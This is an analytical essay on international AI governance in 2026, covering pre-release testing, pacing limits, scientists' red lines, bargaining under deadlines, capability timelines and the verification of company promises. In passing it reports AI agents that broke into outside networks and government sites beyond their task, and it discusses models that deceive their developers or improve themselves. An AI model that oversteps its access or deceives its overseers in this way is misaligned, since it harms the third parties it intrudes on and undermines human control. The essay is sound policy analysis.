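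**Tests before release.** Amodei argued in June that governments should treat frontier models like aeroplanes, with compulsory testing and the power to block or reverse a release. There is some interest in testing on both the US and Chinese sides. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin commentary on what the US–China dialogue should discuss next, Gilad Abiri suggests requirements for developers to meet before they release a system. EconoTimes reported that Bessent's expected agenda for the dialogue included checks on advanced systems before release. China's public summary did not mention them.

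The two governments could start by exchanging test methods without sharing their models. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, also thought cooperation might begin with technical information that isn't sensitive. Each country has its own reasons to test, so neither has to trust the other very much. A country that skipped the tests would get its products to market slightly earlier, but would expose its own citizens to any risks first.

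But a rule about release wouldn't cover the most worrying models. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies, and a developer could use a dangerous model in its own research for months without releasing it. The rule would have to apply before a company gives a model wide internal access or connects it to the internet. Foreign inspectors would find either step much harder to check than a public launch.

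**A speed limit.** Xi's remarks and the Qiushi essay suggest that Chinese leaders share some of the fear behind this proposal. The difficulty is that one side could cheat. Suppose both countries agree to develop AI at half speed and one secretly returns to full speed. It gains half a month of progress on its rival for every month that it escapes detection. If the other side finds out after two months, the cheater has gained only one month. If detection takes two years, the cheater gains a year, enough to wipe out the lead of 6 to 12 months that Amodei thinks American companies usually have over Chinese ones. The gain could be much larger if better AI keeps making research faster.

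Inspectors therefore have to catch large violations within weeks or a few months. This is hard because the forbidden activity is software running on computers that a company also uses for ordinary work. The Washington think tank IFP proposes that the US use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance, without requiring either government to promise to slow down yet.

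The ranking of agreements from easiest to hardest is convincing, but for anyone whose main worry is losing control of superintelligence, the harder agreements are mostly the more important ones. Defenders of starting small can point to the Cold War, when the US and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, and limits on their missiles nine years later. But governments can also use small agreements as an excuse to stop. To reduce that danger, rival governments could use the easy agreements to build what the hardest one would need, such as shared definitions and inspectors who know each other.

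### Do the major powers already agree on the deadliest risks?

GCSP's article argues that the powers have come to agree on four catastrophic risks: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. It also finds growing agreement on which models deserve scrutiny, on testing before release, and on reporting incidents. The article draws on a July 2026 report by the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank.

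The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI singles out almost exactly the same four risks, and policymakers with very different politics arrived at similar lists without negotiating them. But the article's heading, "The four risks nobody disputes", overstates the agreement on the fourth, loss of control, which the article itself calls the most debated and the hardest to define. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out manipulation, and a government that controls its own media will have different ideas about what counts as manipulation. States also carry out cyberattacks themselves, even though they want protection from them.

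The duties differ even more than the lists of risks.

| Rule | Who has to obey it | Before release | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Report serious incidents without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Publish a risk framework, which the company designs itself | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
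| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework | Report within about 72 hours |
| Trump's June 2026 order | Companies that volunteer | Give the government up to 30 days' access | No comparable duty |
| China's TC260 framework | Nobody, since it is guidance | Test for dangerous capabilities | Report serious incidents quickly |

TC260 is a Chinese committee that writes technical standards. Its guidance may influence later laws, but companies can legally ignore it. GCSP's other Chinese example comes from the Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, and Concordia, a consultancy, neither of which can bind Chinese companies. Its example from the United Arab Emirates is a framework written by G42, a private company. The Great American AI Act, which the article cites for its computing threshold, was a discussion draft in Congress.

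China does require testing by law, but much of it concerns a different kind of safety. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment. The national standard for these tests lists 31 risks, including discrimination and privacy violations, but the first group is content that violates "core socialist values". A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square could pass and still be able to help with a cyberattack. So a Chinese regulator and a Californian legislator could both say they require developers to assess safety and mean quite different things.

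The thresholds also match less closely than GCSP suggests. The article proposes scrutiny for models trained with about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations, which fits the rules in South Korea and California. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore have heavy duties in the EU and none under California's law.

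The powers largely agree that certain things could go badly wrong, and somewhat less that developers should test for them. They don't yet agree on what a company must do or what happens if it refuses. GCSP accepts that shared concern doesn't amount to a policy. Its most useful suggestion is a common definition of a critical incident, covering events such as stolen model weights, harmful autonomous attacks, and deception that gets past safety measures. The US and China could adopt this definition for their new channel without first aligning their laws.

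### Dialogues between scientists

Scientists have been discussing definitions like these for longer than diplomats have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent researchers from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The group first met in England in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit.

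At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power
- help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out harmful cyberattacks by itself
- consistently deceive its designers or regulators

In Venice that September, they called for agreements on emergency preparedness and for research into verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to set verifiable red lines.

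These meetings can influence official talks partly because some participants also advise governments. Xue Lan, for example, chairs an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance, and Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, which has an advisory panel of government nominees. Scientists can also suggest compromises that diplomats can't, because nobody will treat the suggestion as an official concession and neither government loses face if it is rejected.

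It is hard to show how much of this reaches the leaders. Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons eight months after the Beijing meeting, and both governments now regularly use the phrase "human control". But other unofficial dialogues had worked on military AI for years, and leaders have their own reasons not to want a machine to launch missiles. The scientists who attend are also more worried than average, and the Chinese participants can't go far beyond what their government tolerates.

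The first red line shows how much work remains for the officials. In 2024 it seemed to rule out recursive self-improvement. Now AI writes most of the code at some frontier developers, and a company accused of crossing the line could reply that a human approved each project. The scientists identified the right danger early, but their wording doesn't specify how much human involvement is enough.

### The calls at the United Nations

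Many other governments raised the same fears when world leaders met in New York in September 2026. On the 21st, the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 governments in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On the 23rd, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre (2026) summarises these events in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

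Guterres's support gives pacing a standing it lacked when only researchers and companies promoted it. But the 22 countries are about a ninth of the UN's members, and the Security Council can't impose anything on the US or China because both have a veto. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

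Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to act without waiting for the United States and China. He calls on every country to license AI systems, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and close its market to companies that fail basic safety requirements. Closing the market is the most promising of these for a country without a frontier developer, because it doesn't need American or Chinese consent. A small country that did this alone would mostly deprive its own citizens of useful products, but a company would find it harder to ignore the EU, or 22 countries acting together.

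### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants rival powers to join a wider agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from his office, he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

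The G20 is a sensible choice because it includes the US and China but is small enough for real bargaining. Trump and Xi have both endorsed human control in some form, and Burnham could build on their incident channel. Other countries could ask to receive the same alerts. But the G20 works by consensus, and Stan reported that the US has already asked it not to govern AI. The independent checks would be the hardest part for the US to accept if they were compulsory, so drafters may have to choose between keeping them and securing US participation.

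Burnham also thinks international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. Waiting could help Britain avoid rules that conflict with whatever the G20 decides. But it also makes it easier for other governments to ask why they should accept duties that Britain hasn't imposed on its own developers.

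### Countries without frontier companies

Most countries have no frontier developer and no seat at the G20, yet AI can still harm them. EconoTimes reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI model in an internal exercise entered non-public parts of a government website for Australian Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia belongs to the G20, but the channel between Washington and Beijing would not have required anyone to warn it. Kenya or Peru would have had even less chance of hearing about a similar incident.

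Supporters of talks between a few powers can reply that only those powers can slow frontier AI development, and that adding another 190 governments would delay the talks. This is a good argument for having a small group negotiate a limit on the pace of development. It is a much weaker argument for sharing incident alerts only within that group, because telling more countries about a dangerous AI agent doesn't let any of them block a deal.

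Countries without frontier AI companies also have influence. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Countries in the Gulf and Southeast Asia host data centres, and the US extended its export controls to overseas data centres because Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad. If only the US and China limited the pace of AI development, a developer might move its research to one of these countries.

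India and many poorer countries may want something in return for joining an agreement. According to GCSP, they judge AI governance largely by who gets access to frontier models and on what terms. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons similarly gave up the right to build them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. Many of them still complain that the nuclear powers haven't kept their side of the deal, so vague promises to share the benefits of AI may not persuade them. China is already making offers, and in July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, Asia Times reported. If a country gets models and data centres from one power and only restrictions from an international agreement, it has little reason to help enforce the agreement.

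## How time pressure changes the chance of agreement

Governments took almost three years to get from the Bletchley declaration to an incident channel between Washington and Beijing. Some forecasters now think AI could take over AI research in about one year. A short deadline makes agreement harder in some ways, because people have less time to gather evidence, learn to trust each other and get a treaty through a parliament, so they tend to settle for whatever text already exists. But a deadline also gives people more to lose by stalling, and it gets the attention of leaders who would otherwise be busy with something else.

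### What happens in bargaining experiments

Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker named the deadline effect in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988). In their experiments, pairs of people bargained by computer over lottery tickets that gave each of them a chance at a prize. If a pair hadn't agreed when time ran out, neither person could win. A large share of the deals came in the last few seconds. Changing the experimental conditions affected the terms of the deals much more than their timing.

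Outside the laboratory, agreements also cluster near the deadline. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, cite a sample of civil court cases in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13% on the day itself.

Waiting until the deadline to agree is risky when time is short. In an experiment in Turkey, 360 students worked in pairs, playing department heads who had to divide a salary budget. One student in each pair had done better in a quiz and could argue for two-thirds of the money, because the company had previously paid the better performer that share. The other could argue for half. If they didn't agree, both got nothing.

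| Time to bargain | Pairs that failed to agree |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.5% |
| 90 seconds | 31.4% |
| 45 seconds | 38.1% |

The students with 90 seconds still had time to exchange about five proposals per pair. Their concessions were about as large as those of the students with ten minutes, and the pairs that agreed divided the money in almost the same way. So the short deadline affected whether people agreed much more than what they agreed on. It seemed to do most harm to pairs whose first proposals were far apart, although the evidence for that is weaker.

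Deadlines can also shift power from one side to the other. Gneezy and colleagues had 96 people play a game in which one player offered the other a share of 25 tokens. If the second player rejected the offer, the first had to raise it or walk away, leaving both with nothing. The average accepted offer was 13.3 tokens without a deadline, 11.5 with a three-minute deadline and 10.5 with a one-minute deadline. Offers fell because the first player could wait and make a final offer too late for the other to refuse safely. Talks also failed more often, with the numbers of agreements implying failure rates of 13% without a deadline, 20% with three minutes and 22% with one.

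Other research points the opposite way. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), which combined the results of earlier studies, found that people under high time pressure made more concessions, cooperated more and were more likely to reach agreement. But time pressure had less effect on how people negotiated when the talks were complex or the opponent was inflexible. AI talks are usually complex, and several of the parties have taken firm public positions, so the Turkish result is probably the better guide to them. Neither kind of study closely resembles the real situation, though.

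### How AI differs from the laboratory

The students could all see the same clock, but nobody knows when the time for an agreement on AI will run out. A negotiator who is optimistic about getting better terms has a good reason to wait for a known deadline, but if the deadline could arrive at any moment, they might lose the whole deal by waiting. In some mathematical models of bargaining, the last-minute rush disappears for this reason. That would help AI negotiations, but only if the parties believe that time could run out soon. A government that expects nothing dramatic for 20 years won't hurry just because the exact date is unknown.

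The students also lost equally if they failed to agree. Theory suggests that people make more deals when failing to agree would be worse for them. For someone who expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everybody, nothing could be worse, but a company or country that expects to win the race may think it will do well without an agreement. The same short time limit can then make one side desperate for a deal and the other less interested in one. The desperate side may have to accept poor terms, as the second players did in Gneezy and colleagues' game.

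Students in a bargaining experiment can accept an offer by pressing a button, but a treaty takes more steps. The American president generally needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify one, and inspectors have to start work before anyone can rely on its limits. A president who is short of time can use an executive agreement instead, which doesn't need a Senate vote, but the next president can usually abandon it more easily.

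Organisers can set their own firm deadlines, such as a summit, but this works only if missing the date has consequences. Ministers in Seoul set the Paris summit as their deadline for risk thresholds, missed it, and faced no consequences.

A deadline can also come too soon for people to learn what they need to know. In *Optimal Deadlines for Agreements*, Damiano, Li and Suen (2010) analyse negotiations in which delay harms the parties but produces information that improves the decision. The best date for a decision about AI depends on what people could learn by waiting. A week might be enough to agree that companies will report break-ins, but a limit on capabilities requires measurements that nobody has yet agreed on.

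### What two extra years could be worth

A simple calculation shows how much time might matter. Suppose there is an even chance of reaching some agreement within five years, and that the chance in any month is the same as long as nobody has agreed yet. The probability of agreement within t years is then

1 − 0.5^(t ÷ 5)

which is about 19% for 1.5 years and 38% for 3.5 years. Two extra years would double the chance of success, although failure would still be more likely. The five-year figure is only an illustration, and nobody has good evidence for the true one.

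In reality, the rate would change over time. An incident can make agreement more likely for a while, because leaders have to respond and opponents find it harder to say that the danger is imaginary. Lobbying can make agreement less likely, and so can new competitors, because more companies have to agree. Stock market listings may also make it less likely, because each listing creates shareholders who could lose money from a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI for more than $1 trillion.

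The table shows how such changes would affect the example.

| Assumption | Agreement within 1.5 years | Agreement within 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 19% | 38% |
| Nobody can complete an agreement in the first year | 7% | 29% |
| An incident triples the rate for six months | 29% | 46% |
| New competitors halve the rate after 1.5 years | 19% | 29% |

The second row is probably the most realistic for a treaty, because officials need time to draft it. In that case two extra years help much more, raising the chance more than fourfold. Extra time helps less in the last row, where more companies learn to build dangerous systems while governments talk, so a later agreement is not always easier to reach.

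The example treats every agreement as equally good. People under time pressure may agree sooner by dropping the parts that would have made the agreement work, so the pressure can make an agreement more likely without improving the chance of preventing a disaster.

### How much time is left?

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks.

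Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their dates for the superhuman researcher ranged from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, depending on how they extended the trend.

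The change was sudden. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. This can be a reason to worry, because progress has been faster than even people who expected fast progress thought likely. It is also a reason to be cautious about the new dates, which come partly from the same model that had just failed to predict the speed-up.

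In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) predicts slower progress. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings, but argues that they concern only the automation of AI research. An AI could become superhuman at designing AI and still need a long time to collect the data required for other kinds of work. METR's report contains no evidence about how long that would take. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration, which would mean that less of it comes from AI improving AI.

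Views differ on how fast AI will advance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026). According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. In September, the futurist Ramez Naam gave reasons to doubt that self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion at all (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam, 2026).

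In the constant-rate example, the chance of agreement is about 14% by the end of 2027 and about 43% by the end of 2030. So people who disagree only about when the decisive moment will come could reasonably favour different strategies. Someone who expects it in 2027 should use existing institutions and accept a crude rule, while someone who expects it after 2030 has time to build better institutions first and may think the crude rule would hinder that work.

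The disagreement also makes each side suspicious of the other. People used deadlines strategically in laboratory experiments, so a company that warns there is no time to lose may seem to be rushing governments into rules that suit it, while one that asks for more research may seem to be stalling. Both suspicions are sometimes right. Negotiators can avoid part of this argument with conditional commitments, which depend on an event instead of a date.

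Tying a campaign to one date is also risky. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, opponents will probably use the forecast to mock later warnings, as they used the 2023 pause letter. Lifland and colleagues give a range of probabilities, but journalists and politicians may remember only the year.

### How long past agreements took

The slow cases are discouraging when compared with these forecasts. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to start work on international rules for autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported. Experts have two more years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. If talks on advanced AI began today and took that long, they would not produce rules until the 2040s.

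Other agreements took much less time.

| Agreement | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of nuclear accidents | 5 months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 | Took effect the next month |
| Washington–Moscow hotline | 8 months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 | In use within months |
| First US–Soviet missile limits | 2½ years of talks, 1969–72 | Froze some types of missile launcher |
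| EU AI Act | 3 years and 4 months from proposal to law, 2021–24 | Many duties took effect later |
| Nuclear safety convention | 8 years after Chernobyl | Countries review each other's safety, without penalties |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban | Under 3 years of formal talks, 1994–96 | Not in force 30 years later |

The two responses to Chernobyl are especially useful to compare because they followed the same accident. Governments took only five months to agree to tell each other about accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Negotiators could start from guidelines on such reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. But rebuilding a power station costs far more than reporting an accident, and governments took eight years to agree on even modest duties concerning the safety of the reactors themselves.

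The difference fits what has happened with AI so far. The incident channel between the US and China resembles the first Chernobyl agreement, and a limit on the speed of AI development would be much harder to agree on than either. The test ban also shows that a treaty can stall after it is signed. The US signed it in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, and it can't take effect without American ratification.

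These examples don't show how long AI rules will take. People remember successful treaties more readily than proposals that nobody pursued, so the list probably makes agreement look easier than it is. On the other hand, AI may help officials draft texts and design inspections faster than they could in 1986, though it won't do much to speed up a government that doesn't want to agree.

### Did the shocks of 2026 speed things up?

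The first shock was the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, and the employees' appeal *Pacing the Frontier* followed before the end of the month. The next came on 7 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years working on AI training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first."

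Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Coxon's warning may have had more effect because current colleagues publicly supported it, as Nolan reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that concern was greater among more senior employees. He also cited the recent break-ins, which gave readers a concrete reason to take the warning seriously.

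The next steps came quickly at first.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after the resignation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace | 5 |
| 25 September | Xi's state visit ends with plans for an incident channel | 18 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | 22 |
| 22 November | OpenAI's chief scientist proposes limits but gives no number | 76 |
| 30 November | Amodei and Altman publish further proposals | 84 |

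Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). ABC News described the leaders' agreement as following Coxon's resignation, but this doesn't prove that the resignation caused it. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", and the day before Coxon left, OpenAI's chief scientist had published a blog post supporting a slowdown. The resignation probably brought forward or drew attention to statements that some of these people were already inclined to make.

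The incident channel is even weaker evidence for the effect of shocks, because Trump and Xi had agreed in May, before the break-in, to hold talks on AI. The break-in may have influenced what their officials discussed.

The shocks clearly changed what people were willing to say, and companies adopted some voluntary measures soon afterwards, but the shocks did much less to produce binding limits. Almost three months after the resignation, no government had imposed a common pace, and the companies were still proposing different ways to measure one. Work on stronger models also continued. Nolan reported that on 28 August, weeks after the break-in, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training to investigate incidents.

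Three months may be too short to test whether a shock leads to agreement, since even the Chernobyl reporting agreement took five. But the Chernobyl negotiators had an international agency and existing guidelines, while the AI companies and governments had to invent much of what they needed. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official quoted by ABC News, said that we tolerate serious AI failures but not plane crashes. After a plane crash, investigators with legal powers start work immediately. A similar investigative body for AI would not by itself prevent the next incident, but it would make people more likely to learn from it before their attention moved on.

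A shock can also set back an agreement. If the July agents had broken into a Chinese government network, American and Chinese officials might have spent the autumn accusing each other. Even a frightening forecast can make agreement harder, because a country that expects superintelligence next year has a stronger reason to race for it. People who want agreement can draft rules in quiet periods instead of hoping for a disaster, so that officials have a better text ready if an incident makes them want one quickly.

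### Too early to know, too late to change

Campaigners who wait for clear evidence can run into the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. In the early 1900s, for example, a British royal commission was especially worried about the dust that cars threw up from unpaved roads. By the time people learned about smog and climate change, whole cities had been built around cars.

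AI fits this description in part. In 2023 people could only guess how autonomous agents might misbehave, and by 2026 they had real break-ins to study. Over the same period, companies came to depend on AI and investors put enormous sums into it. Rapid progress makes the dilemma worse, because the time between the first clear warning and the point of no return may be very short, and there may be none if AI improves itself fast enough.

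In another way, AI is easier to change than roads. Developers replace their models every few months, so a government can apply a rule to the next model without taking away the ones people already use. This works only while governments can still control the developers, and it doesn't help with models whose weights anyone can download.

Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, that could mean a temporary limit that expires after a year unless governments renew it. Sceptics would have less to fear from a bad rule, and worried people would get some protection without waiting for proof. But opponents could wait for the limit to expire. Drafters could require a review of the evidence well before the expiry date, so the parties wouldn't have to do all their bargaining in the last week.

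### Buying time also takes agreement

A long slowdown in AI development would give people more time to agree on rules, but it would itself require agreement among the same companies and governments that can't yet agree on them. Negotiating the slowdown could use up the time they already have.

Asking for extra time is worthwhile mainly when the request is quick to settle or much more likely to succeed than the main agreement. In the earlier example, suppose there are 1.5 years left and a separate deal to add two years has a 30% chance of success. If officials can negotiate both at once, the chance of reaching the main agreement rises from 19% to about 25%. If the separate deal takes all their attention for six months, the chance stays at about 19%, because the months they lose when it fails cancel out what they gain when it succeeds.

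Some steps don't need anyone else's consent. Anthropic could delay its next training run on its own, and a government can make rules for developers in its own country. These steps are small so far. A two-month delay would raise the chance in the example only from 19% to about 21%. A short delay could help more if officials use it to test the arrangements for a longer one, because the test would also make the longer delay easier to agree on.

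Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. That order makes sense if a national government can impose the pause quickly, because negotiators would then have more time to persuade China. It is riskier if the pause is voluntary, because each company would have to trust its rivals while the talks continued. People who expect slower progress may refuse even a short pause, since they don't think time is running out. They might accept a pause that begins only when an agreed measure of acceleration reaches a stated level, but the companies would then have to let somebody else measure it.

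## Checking whether an agreement is kept

Anthropic has already let an outsider measure how fast its AI is improving. METR published the results in November 2026, and people still disagreed about whether the company had reached one of its own thresholds. So checking an agreement takes more than measurement. Four tests help to tell an agreement that will change what people do from one that exists only in words:

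- The parties read the text the same way.
- Someone has given up something of value.
- An outsider can check what the parties do.
- The promise would survive a change of interest or leadership.

### Do the parties read it the same way?

The best evidence comes from asking each party separately, before anyone signs, how the text applies to particular cases. Suppose two companies each sort 20 imaginary incidents into those they would have to report and those they wouldn't. Each would report 16, and they give the same answer on 14. That is 70% agreement, which sounds fairly good. But if each had picked 16 incidents at random, they would still agree on about 68% of the cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is then

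(0.70 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.06

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two companies have signed the same sentence but hardly share an interpretation of it.

Something similar happened with Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. METR also disagreed with the company about an earlier date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted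 that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

The threshold is in the middle of METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, so Anthropic can reasonably say it will be reached soon, and a critic can reasonably say it already has been. A better text would state how certain the evaluators have to be that the threshold has been reached. For example, it could count as reached once they think there is a 30% chance that it has been.

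Drafters can get round this test by wording a promise so loosely that nobody can break it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies that signed the White House Accord "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027, so a company that tries and fails has still kept its promise. It is also doubtful that the committee is independent. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, reports Mark Zuckerberg's explanation that the committee is each company's own board of directors.

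### What has anyone given up?

A promise burdens a party only as far as it changes what the party would have done anyway, so the easiest way to cheat is to promise something already planned. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff had been working inside Anthropic since 12 August. That was a month before Amodei publicly promised to admit embedded evaluators. The access is still valuable, but METR's November report may well have appeared without the promise.

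Delaying training is more expensive, though a company could announce a delay to a project that was already late. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's speed with its public position. The contrast is fair for the period METR studied, but METR finished its work on 29 October, before Anthropic began a six-week delay to its next model.

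A later measurement might not detect the delay either. If all of Anthropic's progress stopped for six weeks in a year, its rate for that year would fall from 2 to about 1.8 times the old rate, well within METR's range of uncertainty. To verify a delay this short, someone would have to look at the company's training schedule and how it used its computers.

### Can an outsider check?

Outsiders are most useful when they find something that a company has missed or kept quiet. Görgen reports that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission without OpenAI noticing. The company did learn in August about its agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare website, but it told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later it left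 the case off a list of incidents that it published with its reporting protocol.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside checks "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. A company can also invite a respected evaluator to answer a narrow question. The answer may be accurate for one training run, but the public may take it as approval of the whole company. Evaluators can guard against this by insisting on the right to say publicly what they weren't allowed to see.

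### Will the promise last?

We learn most about a promise when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines. By June 2026 all four had weakened or dropped those pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). When Senator Sanders told three of these companies in August that the time to pause had come, they had already retreated from their pledges.

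Making a pause depend on what rivals do can be sensible, but adding that condition later weakened a promise people had already relied on, and nobody consulted them. If the promise had included the condition from the start, it would have looked less impressive but been more reliable.

A company can also keep the same wording but change how it measures the threshold, or who decides whether a model has reached it. Laws and contracts make this harder. California's law lets a large developer revise its safety framework, but the developer has to publish any material change and justify it within 30 days. The Accord has no legal force, so a new president or chief executive could ignore it.

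### How companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on issues such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric, based on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

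The study measured disclosure, so a company that scored zero for protecting its weights may still have good security and prefer not to publish details that could help thieves. A company could also earn a high score by writing a lot about mediocre practices. Outsiders had little besides disclosure to measure, because the White House had created no mechanism to monitor what companies did. Much of the wording was also too vague to show what would count as compliance.

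At the Seoul summit in May 2024, twenty companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. By November 2025, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

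In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. They gave low scores, which they accept may be natural in a young field, but they also found many commitments too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had done what it promised.

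These scores measure what companies promised, so a company could score well for an excellent framework and then ignore it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that outsiders should check whether companies follow their frameworks, since this is often unclear. Anthropic and G42 had already agreed to commission such reviews.

The AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the category for existential safety, no company scored above a D+.

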